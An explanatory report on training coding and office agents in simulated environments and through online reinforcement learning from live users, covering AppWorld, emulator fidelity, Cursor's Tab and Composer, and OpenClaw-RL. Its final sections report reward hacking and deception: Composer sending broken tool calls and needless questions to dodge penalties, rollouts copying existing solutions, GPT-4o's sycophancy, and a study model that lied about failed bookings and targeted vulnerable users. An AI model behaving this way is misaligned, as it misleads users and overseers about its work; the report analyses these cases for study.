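Office work often crosses several applications, so designers of a simulated company build a version of each one and fill them with invented people whose records match across all of them. They also write tasks with automatic checks. Researchers built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and CRMArena-Pro, a simulated sales and customer-service operation, to test agents.

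AppWorld, which simulates a person's digital life, provides better evidence about training. Its nine applications, including email, payments and a phone, accept 457 kinds of request in total. In one task, the user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip and asks the agent to pay them based on their text messages. The agent has to read the messages, work out a third of a $330 hotel bill, and pay the right Alice. The checks confirm that the agent made the requested changes and no others. Without the second condition, an agent that paid everyone called Alice would earn the full reward in training.

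In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model at Apple on just 24 AppWorld scenarios, each with three variants. The model made six attempts at each task, and each attempt's reward was the share of checks it passed.

| | Standard test | Harder test, with new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2% | 21.0% |
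| Fine-tuned on its own successful attempts | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI o1, without training in AppWorld | 61.9% | 36.7% |

The gain on the harder test suggests that the model learned more than the 24 scenarios. After training, it read an application's documentation about 1.6 times as often, gave up after a failed request about a third as often, and almost stopped assuming facts it could look up, such as passwords, which it had sometimes invented before. The new habits should be useful in any set of applications.

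Chen and colleagues argue that the variety of the model's attempts prevented it from memorising solutions, despite the small number of training tasks. Of 100 attempts at one task after training, 98 succeeded, and 94 of those used different sequences of requests. The training method also affected the score on the standard test, which fell from 71.3% to 61.9% when the researchers divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, the step that Cursor omits.

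AppWorld leaves out much of what makes office work hard. Its services never fail temporarily, its requests are never ambiguous or impossible, and nobody tries to cheat the user. The agent also doesn't need to ask for confirmation before it sends money, so a model trained only on AppWorld could learn to pay without asking. A company would need to add tasks in which the agent should ask first.

### Comparing the copy with the original

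A team tests a twin's fidelity by sending the same requests to the twin and the original and looking for differences. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues did this with Azurite, Microsoft's imitation of its storage services, and LocalStack, another company's imitation of Amazon's. They generated sequences of requests automatically, compared the answers and error messages, and checked the stored data before and after. Of 255 kinds of request, 94 (37%) could produce different behaviour. The imitations' developers had marked 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

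The researchers sorted the differences by their effect on programmers, but each type would also affect an agent in training. In 35 cases, code that passes on the copy can fail on the real service, so an agent would learn a method that breaks in use. In 45, the copy causes a failure that the real service wouldn't, which would discourage an agent from using a valid method. In the other 18, the copy gives a misleading or less helpful error, so an agent would get poor practice at working out what went wrong.

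Seven of the differences didn't show in the response. When a program restores a deleted storage container, the real service restores its contents too, while Azurite creates an empty container and returns the same response. A team that compares only responses would miss this, so it should also read back the stored data after every change.

Mazhar and colleagues also ran the test suites of ten open-source projects on the copies and the real services. In five projects, 100 tests in total gave different results, and 96 of those passed on the copy but failed on the real service. One project, whose tests delete a container and create another with the same name, accounted for 79. The real service deletes the container in the background and returns a message to try again later. Azurite deletes it at once, so an agent trained there would get no practice at waiting for a deletion to finish.

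The raw mismatch rate can therefore be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Suppose the shop tests its payments twin and gets these invented results:

| Request | Share of the agent's calls | Calls that differ | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a charge | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Charge with a new key | 15% | 2% | 0.3 points |
| Charge with a used key | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
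| Refund | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |

The four mismatch rates average 10.75%, or 4.5% when weighted by use. At the weighted rate, if mismatches were independent, a rollout of 20 calls would have a 60% chance of containing at least one. Many would be harmless, such as a missing field that the agent never reads.

The 30% matters for training. The team finds that the twin correctly repeats its earlier answer after a successful charge but tries the card again after a refusal. This mismatch affects only 3% of all calls, but it involves the behaviour that caused the engineer's bug. Suppose two of four rollouts create a new key and two only lengthen the delay. On the real service the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. On the faulty twin all four retries succeed, so every reward is 1 and the model learns nothing. If the reward also penalised long rollouts, the model could learn to prefer the wrong fix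 because it takes fewer steps. The team should therefore fix the mismatches that can change which rollouts succeed before working on the overall rate.

Mu and colleagues' experiment showed that some differences most software would ignore, such as the order of fields in a response, also affect a model. The team should therefore compare the text the agent reads as well as the data in it. The comparison has to skip identifiers and times, which will always differ. Sending each sequence to the original system twice shows what else varies when the input is the same.

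A clone may differ from the real system even if testing finds no mismatches. If a team tries 300 independent, representative calls and finds none, the true mismatch rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a rollout of 50 calls would have roughly a 40% chance of including at least one mismatch.

The original also keeps changing. A team can run the same sequences every night against the payments company's test accounts and record the date and version of each new mismatch. It can then pause the tasks that use the affected request until the twin is fixed. Existing tools can do part of this. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on imitating services for software tests, describes tools such as Pact, which check that a service still supports the interactions its users depend on. These tools cover only interactions somebody has written down. *MIRAGE* adds that earlier systems in which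 a language model imitates the service, including one used for training, had checked only whether the answers were plausible.

### Whether the skill carries over

A high match rate doesn't show that an agent trained in a copy does better on the original. Chen and colleagues trained and tested in AppWorld, and Rong and colleagues did both on the real console, so neither study measured transfer from a copy to the original. The closest result is from Kar and colleagues, who got better performance on live websites after training on artificial ones. But public websites are simpler than a company's internal systems because most tasks on them only involve looking things up.

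To measure transfer, a team needs the agent's success rate before and after training, both in the twin and on the real service. Suppose it rises from 40% to 70% in the twin and from 35% to 50% on the real service. The gain is 30 points in the twin and 15 on the real service, so half of the improvement carried over. The rest may be knowledge of the twin's peculiarities. A team that measured only in the twin would expect twice the benefit that customers get.

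That estimate needs more real tasks than teams might expect. With 100 separate tasks before training and another 100 after, the 15-point gain would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With 400 each, the margin would be about 7. The agent would also change real data, so the team would need test accounts and code to prepare and clean them, as Alibaba has. A few hundred such tests cost far less than training on the real system, which can require many thousands of rollouts.

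## Learning online from live users

Even an accurate copy of a service leaves out the person who gives the agent instructions. Online reinforcement learning trains on how real users behave. Cursor used it first for Tab, a small model that suggests code as the user types, and then for its agent, Composer. Tab is easier to understand because it makes one suggestion at a time and gets a reaction within seconds.

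### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that Tab makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. Often the user's next action can't be predicted from the code, and a wrong guess interrupts their work. The model should then show nothing, so the reward has to make that the better choice in those cases.

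Jain's example gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept the suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is above zero, the reward for silence, only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Choosing t means deciding how annoying a bad suggestion is, since one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones at a 25% threshold but only one at 50%.

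The threshold is a minimum, so the average accept rate is higher. If half of the suggestions on screen have a 30% chance of acceptance and half have a 60% chance, users accept 45% of them. Jain uses 25% only as an illustration and doesn't give Tab's real threshold. Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

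An older approach filters the model's suggestions without changing the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. A filter can only discard suggestions, whereas training the model can also change them, for example from ten lines the user would probably reject to the one line they would probably accept.

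### From reactions to an update

Nobody has a formula for how a user will react, so the developer can't calculate directly how a change in the weights would change the reward. The policy gradient theorem solves this problem. A "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the Tab model. To raise the average reward J, the developer moves the weights in this direction:

∇J = average of [∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

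The situation s is the user's code, the action a is the model's suggestion (or no suggestion), and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. R is the reward, which the developer sets based on whether the user pressed Tab. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the action more likely. Training therefore makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative.

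Suppose the model only chooses whether to show one particular suggestion, a single weight controls that choice, and the model currently shows the suggestion 60% of the time. If a sigmoid function converts the weight into a probability, ∇ log π is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when the model shows the suggestion. Each acceptance then raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, each rejection lowers it by 0.1, and showing nothing leaves it unchanged. In 1,000 requests, the model shows the suggestion 600 times. If users accept it 40% of the time, the 240 acceptances add 72 to the weight and the 360 rejections subtract 36, so the model will show it more often. If they accept it 10% of the time, the acceptances add 18 and the rejections subtract 54, so the model will show it less often. At 25%, the two amounts are equal and the weight doesn't change overall.

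The developer also learns nothing when the model stays silent. If the model shows a suggestion for 1% of requests, 1,000 requests produce only 10 reactions, so a model that wrongly shows too few suggestions will take a long time to recover. *Deep Personalization* (2026) raises the same concern about Coco, an assistant that offers help without being asked. If Coco learned only from acceptances and rejections, it could intervene less and less, and so get less feedback. Its developers therefore also look at what users do on their computers afterwards to find moments when help might have been welcome. The system uses these guesses about what users wanted to revise the assistant's prompt.

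### Why the data must come from the current model

The formula averages over actions drawn from the model that the developer is updating. After one update, the stored reactions come from the previous version. In the example, suppose the update cuts the chance of showing the suggestion from 60% to 20%. Over 1,000 requests, the old model showed it 600 times, while the new model would show it 200 times. Reusing the old record would make the next step three times too large.

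The developer could correct for this by multiplying the weight of each old showing by the new probability divided by the old, which here is a third. That works for a single choice but badly for text, because the probability of a suggestion is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 100-token suggestion 5% more likely, the correction is 1.05¹⁰⁰, so one user's reaction would count about 131 times. Capping the correction keeps training stable but makes the estimate less accurate.

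Corrections cannot supply users' reactions to suggestions that the old model never made. Repeated training on old data can also push a change too far. If users disliked the previous version's long suggestions, updates on their reactions would keep shortening suggestions that were already short enough.

Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects fresh reactions before the next step. In September 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough for 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Only some of them lead to a suggestion, and Cursor can't train on the sessions of users who have Privacy Mode on. A product with 400,000 requests a day would need two to three months to receive as many, so it could make only four to six updates a year if it needed batches of that size.

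With short cycles, consecutive updates may be based on data from quite different users, because two hours of data come mostly from whichever part of the world is at work. Jain doesn't discuss this drawback. A developer could reduce the effect by giving each region a fixed weight in every batch.

### What Tab gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The improvement came from fewer rejected suggestions. The size of that drop depends on the original accept rate, which Jain doesn't give. The table shows the results for 1,000 original suggestions at three assumed rates.

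| Original accept rate | Accepted, before and after | Rejected, before and after | Change in rejected suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 → 202 | 800 → 588 | −27% |
| 30% | 300 → 303 | 700 → 487 | −30% |
| 40% | 400 → 404 | 600 → 386 | −36% |

If the 28% meant percentage points, an accept rate of 30% would have risen to 58%, and users would have accepted about 458 suggestions instead of 300. Cursor would probably have advertised such a large gain, so the 28% is more likely a relative increase.

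Tab could have written less code even if the number of accepted suggestions stayed constant, because those suggestions could have become shorter. Jain doesn't report their length or how much of the code users kept. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes A/B tests in which a separate model filtered out weak suggestions. The accept rate improved, but the share of code that came from the completion tool fell. A second model, which decided when to request a suggestion, had a smaller effect on quality. It also didn't significantly reduce the number of suggestions generated, which surprised the researchers.

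### Testing on live users without training on them

Microsoft had the same aim for GitHub Copilot but used live users only to compare finished versions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the company replaced three models with one. The old models completed code at the cursor, suggested edits nearby and suggested edits further away. One design principle is that a suggestion must be worth the interruption, since even a correct edit can be unwanted. During reinforcement learning, a language model graded each suggestion as good or bad.

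Microsoft made the change in two phases. In the first, a model that combined the two kinds of edit cut the time before a suggestion appeared by 6.77% and the amount of text generated by 58.93%, with no significant loss in how many suggestions users accepted. The second phase added completion at the cursor. Users dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimated changes in how much suggested code users accepted and kept were slightly negative, but also not significant.

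A change to the editor had a larger effect than the new model. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it, dismissals fell by 22.40% with the same model checkpoint. A company comparing models by dismissals therefore has to keep the editor fixed. Cursor doesn't say whether the editor changed between the two versions of Tab.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning systems in use, argues for training on live reactions. A deployed agent is rarely as good as it could be, and developers who ignore its reward signal until they decide on the next update give up performance indefinitely. The argument is strongest when the signal measures what the developer wants, and a press of the Tab key measures that only roughly. Microsoft gave up continuous improvement, but its engineers could test a fixed model for as long as they liked before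 releasing it widely.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended the method from Tab to Composer, under the name "real-time RL". Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent, and data pipelines send the records to the training system. Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint. It converts these into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that picks a model for them.

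The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release up to four checkpoints a day. Because the cycle is short, all or almost all the data come from the model in training. Copying the weights to the servers probably accounts for little of the five hours. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, says the full model is about a terabyte, but the difference between two training steps can be 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to switch versions. He was describing simulated training, and the larger steps of live training may change more of the weights.

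Whole sessions are harder to learn from than single suggestions. In simulated training, the model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, and the average result shows how hard the task is, but a live user usually asks only once. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 40% at hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. With many attempts per task, a success on a hard task would get a weight of +0.6 and a success on an easy one +0.1. With one attempt each, the simplest comparison is with the overall average of 65%, which gives both successes +0.35. These errors cancel out over many sessions, but the developer needs many more sessions to tell how to update the model. Jackson and colleagues confirm that the objective is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

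Training only on fresh data also wastes hardware. According to Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, live training leaves Cursor's processors idle for long periods while the company waits for users. Simulated training can continue while new rollouts are running, though on slightly outdated data. Cassano adds that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people would stop using a bad one and there would be no feedback. Composer therefore first learns to reason and call tools in simulated environments, where failed attempts use some computing time but don't waste customers' time.

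The regression checks have to work at this speed too. If each release scored 0.2 points lower than the last on some skill, the drop would probably be too small to notice in a single check, but it would add up to 6.6 points after 33 releases, about a week's worth. A team can catch this by comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

A five-hour cycle leaves no time for people to review the data, so software alone has to check permissions and remove passwords. If a user deletes a session the next day, the model may have gone through four or five updates since learning from it.

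### What the A/B test of Composer 1.5 showed

Jackson and colleagues published three results for Composer 1.5. The last column of the table shows what each change would do to an invented starting value if the changes are relative.

| Measure | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | 60% of edits → 61.4% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 20% of follow-ups → 19.4% |
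| Latency | −10.3% | 60 seconds → 53.8 seconds |

The gains are modest, but a company that can repeat them every few weeks would soon have a much better product. They are also hard to interpret. The post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or any confidence intervals, so outsiders can't tell how much of each change could be chance. It also leaves out how many training cycles separated the two versions, how long an edit must survive to count as persisting, and how Cursor identifies a dissatisfied message.

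The three measures may also affect each other. People who wait less may complain less, even if the code is no better. The agent might also be faster because it does less work, such as running fewer tests before it replies. Cursor presumably trained on signals similar to these measures, and Composer did learn to exploit its reward by sending broken tool calls and putting off risky edits. A measure that played no part in the reward, such as the number of bugs engineers later trace to the agent's code, would be more convincing.

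*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports an A/B test that compared Gemini with a version Google had fine-tuned for its internal software engineering. With the latter, engineers accepted 4.5% more of the suggested lines, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission rose by 16.8%. This gain is much larger than Cursor's, but Google compared a specialised model with a general one, while Cursor compared versions of a model already specialised for its product. Acceptance and survival can change by very different amounts, so a team that trains on acceptance alone may miss much of what matters to users.

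### When feedback arrives hours later

When Jackson and colleagues wrote their post, most sessions were short, and Composer received a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. They expect agents to work longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often.

If an engineer gives an agent a migration at six in the evening and reviews it at eight the next morning, Cursor may have released two or three new checkpoints in those 14 hours on a five-hour cycle. The engineer's reaction then applies to an outdated version, which brings back the problems of old data. Waiting a full day between updates would keep the data fresh but cut updates from about 33 a week to seven. Cassano expects the cycle to become longer. Cursor was shortening it only while it worked out the right training settings.

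How long the team waits for outcomes also determines which sessions it trains on. If it closes each batch after an hour, the data will contain many quick edits and few migrations, and the model will mostly learn to do quick edits well. The few migrations included will be ones that went wrong early enough for the user to interrupt, so the model could learn to avoid migrations. The team can prevent this by holding back a random sample of all sessions until their outcomes are known, but it then has to train on older data.

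An early reaction can also be wrong. The Friday-evening workaround for the payment retry would still be in the codebase an hour later, so a reward for edits that persist would reinforce it. By the time the engineer replaced it on Monday, the model would have gone through more than ten updates.

Jackson and colleagues argue that feedback on long tasks will be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit. That seems right about the result but not about the steps, since one verdict on a session with hundreds of tool calls doesn't show which call caused the problem. Cursor's hints at single turns can help, but something has to identify the right turn. In the payment retry example, the engineer's correction came right after the wrong edit and named the file to look at. If she hadn't seen the result until the next morning, she might have written only that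 payments still failed.

### Open systems and their simulated users

Two open projects let outsiders examine the method in detail, but neither has published a result from real users.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training. RLinf is an open framework for reinforcement learning. Its developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds and a rejection if the user waits longer or types something else. The rule is simple to implement, but it records a rejection when a user takes 12 seconds to read a long suggestion before accepting it.

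Because each request has only one reaction, the developers couldn't compare several attempts at the same request. They used PPO, an older algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the model, and left out the second model that usually predicts rewards. They acknowledge that this makes the updates noisier.

But they didn't have enough users to train on, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score each completion from 0 to 10. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,000 Python examples and tested it on 1,000 others. Its average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, higher than the 6.545 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the software works and that a small model can learn what a judge prefers, but it is weak evidence that programmers would accept more suggestions. The model also always had to write something, so the test left out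 the choice at the centre of Tab's reward, which is whether to make a suggestion at all. The developers report that they are preparing a test in a real product.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent while someone uses it. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own computer and gets its responses from a model on a server. A judge model reads the user's next message as a reaction to the agent's previous response and votes several times on whether that response was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. In the payment retry, "no, the delay is fine, it's the key, look at the charge client" would produce a reward of −1 and a hint such as "check which key each retry sends".

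The system uses hints much as Cursor does. A badly worded hint can cause extreme changes to the model's token probabilities, so the judge writes several hints and the system picks the one that changes the most likely tokens least. It also caps the size of each change. In an experiment with tool use, responses kept getting longer during training. Without the cap, half of them ended up cut off at the length limit, compared with a fifth with it.

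Cursor makes one large update every few hours, whereas OpenClaw-RL updates the model after every 16 responses. OpenClaw-RL runs serving, judging and training separately, so users never wait for an update. It can use such small batches partly because it aims to fit a few people's preferences. A commercial coding agent has to improve for everyone, and 16 responses would be far too noisy a signal for that.

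In their main experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to simulate a student doing homework, an assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments, all based on school mathematics problems. Each had a preference that the first message didn't mention. The student, for example, didn't want answers that looked AI-written, which they identified by signs such as bold text and numbered lists. The researchers counted the sessions needed before the agent's first response satisfied the preference three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three roles and five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are existing tools that give an agent memory without changing its weights.

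| Method | One model shared by the three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints and rewards worked much better together than separately. With a separate model for each user, the full method needed 15.0 sessions and the memory tools needed 15.1, so training was not meaningfully faster. Training did save the agent from reading stored notes every time. It was clearly faster only when the three users shared a model.

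That advantage might not last with real users. The three roles asked for different kinds of work, so their preferences rarely conflicted. If two engineers wanted opposite things from the same request, a shared set of weights couldn't satisfy both, but an agent could keep separate notes on each. Preferences that a program can detect by looking for bold text are also much easier to learn than an engineer's dislike of a particular code structure. Suh and colleagues' experiments are another reason for caution, since training against a simulated user produced an assistant that people liked no better than the original.

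### Cursor's practice since March 2026

About two weeks after the launch of Composer 2, Cassano confirmed in the Sequoia interview that Cursor was updating a live model every few hours. He declined to describe the reward beyond saying it uses signs of whether users were happy or sad about a response. Jackson and colleagues also planned to adapt Composer to particular organisations or types of work, since a model trained live automatically learns from the people who use the product.

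Cursor's later announcements focus on other kinds of training. For Composer 2.5, in May, Cursor described hints at single turns and a larger set of synthetic tasks, and did not mention live users. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, in July, covers its first model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with agents. A model can learn from old records by predicting their text, even if another model produced it, whereas reinforcement learning on live reactions needs records from the current model. For Grok 4.5's reinforcement learning, groups of agents built difficult environments to specifications written by engineers.

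Cursor may still be learning from live users even though neither announcement mentions it, because a launch announcement describes the work before a release and live training starts afterwards. The announcements also don't report an A/B test like the one for Composer 1.5, so it is unclear whether a much stronger model benefits as much from the method. The gains could be smaller because fewer responses would go wrong, or larger because more people would use the model and provide feedback.

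Longer tasks may also have made live training less attractive. Cursor trained Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI in a longer reinforcement learning run that emphasised problems taking many hours. In a constructed environment, the developer can run many attempts at such a task at once, and a verifier can score each one as soon as the agent finishes. With a live user, the developer would get one attempt and one judgement of it, possibly a day later.

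SpaceX's ownership gives Cursor more computing power, which removes one of the limits on simulated training. When it announced the acquisition in August, Cursor expected access to the world's largest fleet of graphics processors. Extra processors wouldn't make users respond faster, but a larger user base would provide more feedback, and SpaceX has since combined its coding products. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November, and that SpaceX's own command-line tool now runs on Cursor's software for coordinating agents. A model trained in that software could therefore learn from the users of both products. Customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, and their reactions to those models can't serve as on-policy data for a Grok model. The supply of live feedback depends on how many people choose the company's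 own model, which is another reason that model has to be good before online training starts.

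## How models and outsiders exploit live feedback

Frequent model updates based on live users' feedback also reinforce behaviour that earned its reward for the wrong reason. Several pieces of software collect, sort and score users' reactions before the training algorithm receives the scores. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit any of these steps, because live training optimises it against Cursor's whole production system.

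### From a reaction to a reward

In the payment retry, the editor first records what the engineer did. If she gives up without a word, it may record no reaction, so the model can be penalized less for a response that makes people leave than for one that makes them complain. A data pipeline then chooses which sessions to train on, and any rule that drops a type of session also removes the penalty for producing it. Other software labels her messages. If it counted every "okay" as approval, training would favour responses that end by asking for a polite confirmation. Finally, a formula combines the labels with measurements such as how long an edit survives, and rewarding survival favours tiny, safe edits. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

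Even a flawless pipeline would depend on the engineer's judgement, and she can only react to what she sees.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative examples.

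The other case involved edits, which supply part of the reward. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a fix. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

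The post doesn't give the actual rewards, so the table uses invented ones, with +1 for a successful edit and −1 for a failed one, except in the last row.

| Agent's choice | Hard task (20% chance of success) | Easy task (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Broken tool call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken tool call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 |
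| Edit the code, if success earned 0 instead of +1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

On the hard task, a broken call or a question earns 0.6 more on average than an honest attempt. On the easy task, the edit earns more. Under these rewards, the model would still edit whenever it had a better than even chance of success, so its editing rate would drop and then level off. Cursor's didn't level off, and the company hasn't explained the quirk. A reward that only punished bad edits, as in the last row, would keep the rate falling, because even an edit with a 90% chance of success would then be worse than asking.

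Broken calls became more common, even though discarded examples can't change the model directly, because failed edits made the model edit less. Suppose a single weight controls whether the model edits or sends a broken call, and on hard tasks it currently edits 95% of the time. In 1,000 hard tasks, 190 of the 950 edits succeed and 760 fail. Each success raises the weight by 0.05 and each failure lowers it by 0.05, so the total change is −28.5. The model then edits less and sends more broken calls, and it doesn't need to plan this. Once the 50 broken calls count as failures, each one raises the weight by 0.95. That adds 47.5, so the total becomes +19 and the model edits more.

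The size of the penalty also matters. If the penalty for a broken call were only 0.5, the model would still get a higher expected reward by sending one whenever its edit had less than a 25% chance of success.

When an agent asks a question, a team could score the whole exchange instead of the single reply. The question would then get the same score as the edit that follows, minus a small penalty for the interruption. An engineer who asked for a fix to the payment retry would be annoyed by "which file handles payments?", since the agent can look that up, but she might welcome a question before it deleted customer records.

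### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Live users want their work done and object when it isn't, so their complaints act as bug reports for the training system.

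Cheating raises scores in simulations. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team found that coding rollouts that fetched an existing solution passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for the model's rollouts overall. But developers can check more than the score. The Qwen team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that reviews each rollout's behaviour. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

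The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, also argues that users' real reactions are harder to hack than a model that predicts them. In an A/B test, training on real reactions raised watch time by 0.610%, and training with the predictive model raised it by 0.537%. But watch time is itself a reaction, so the test can't show whether viewers valued the videos more.

Cursor's two cases also give its argument limited support. Users presumably disliked getting a broken response or a needless question, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance, and Cursor's account of the second case credits monitoring. Jackson and colleagues claim that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward truly captures what users want. That condition fails if the pipeline loses a complaint or if users like something that is bad for them.

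### GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

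The model passed its automated tests, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured agreeableness. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

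OpenAI gathered ratings and then released one large update, so this wasn't live training in Cursor's sense, but the reward came from the same kind of source. The case partly supports Cursor, because wide use revealed within days what the tests had missed. But the users in the A/B test, who were supposed to be the safeguard, had approved of the model. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

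More than one model has this problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude.ai conversations, looking for those in which relying on the assistant could disempower people in ways they might regret. Such conversations were a small minority, but those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The researchers note that some people may want to defer to the assistant. Even so, a model trained on these ratings would be rewarded for producing more conversations like these.

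The equivalent in coding is an agent that sounds confident, declares the bug fixed and doesn't mention the tests it skipped. Programmers should catch more of this than people seeking personal advice do, but they could still miss a fault that appears later, such as the one in the Friday-evening workaround.

### Misleading the users who are easiest to influence

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned, eight-billion-parameter model over several rounds. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and gave positive or negative feedback, which the researchers used to train the model further.

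In one setting that closely resembles agent work, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

In a setting modelled on therapy, only some users gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged harmful habits. When these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from these users and −1 from everyone else, and a sensible answer earns 0. Encouraging everybody would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the 2% would average +0.02. The targeted policy has the highest reward, and the other 98% of users never see the harmful behaviour.

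The safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, with little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard benchmarks for agreeableness and toxicity showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users. The model's written reasoning was little help because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

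All of these users were simulated, and a language model determined what they would like. The result shows what the training method can produce if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a real product.

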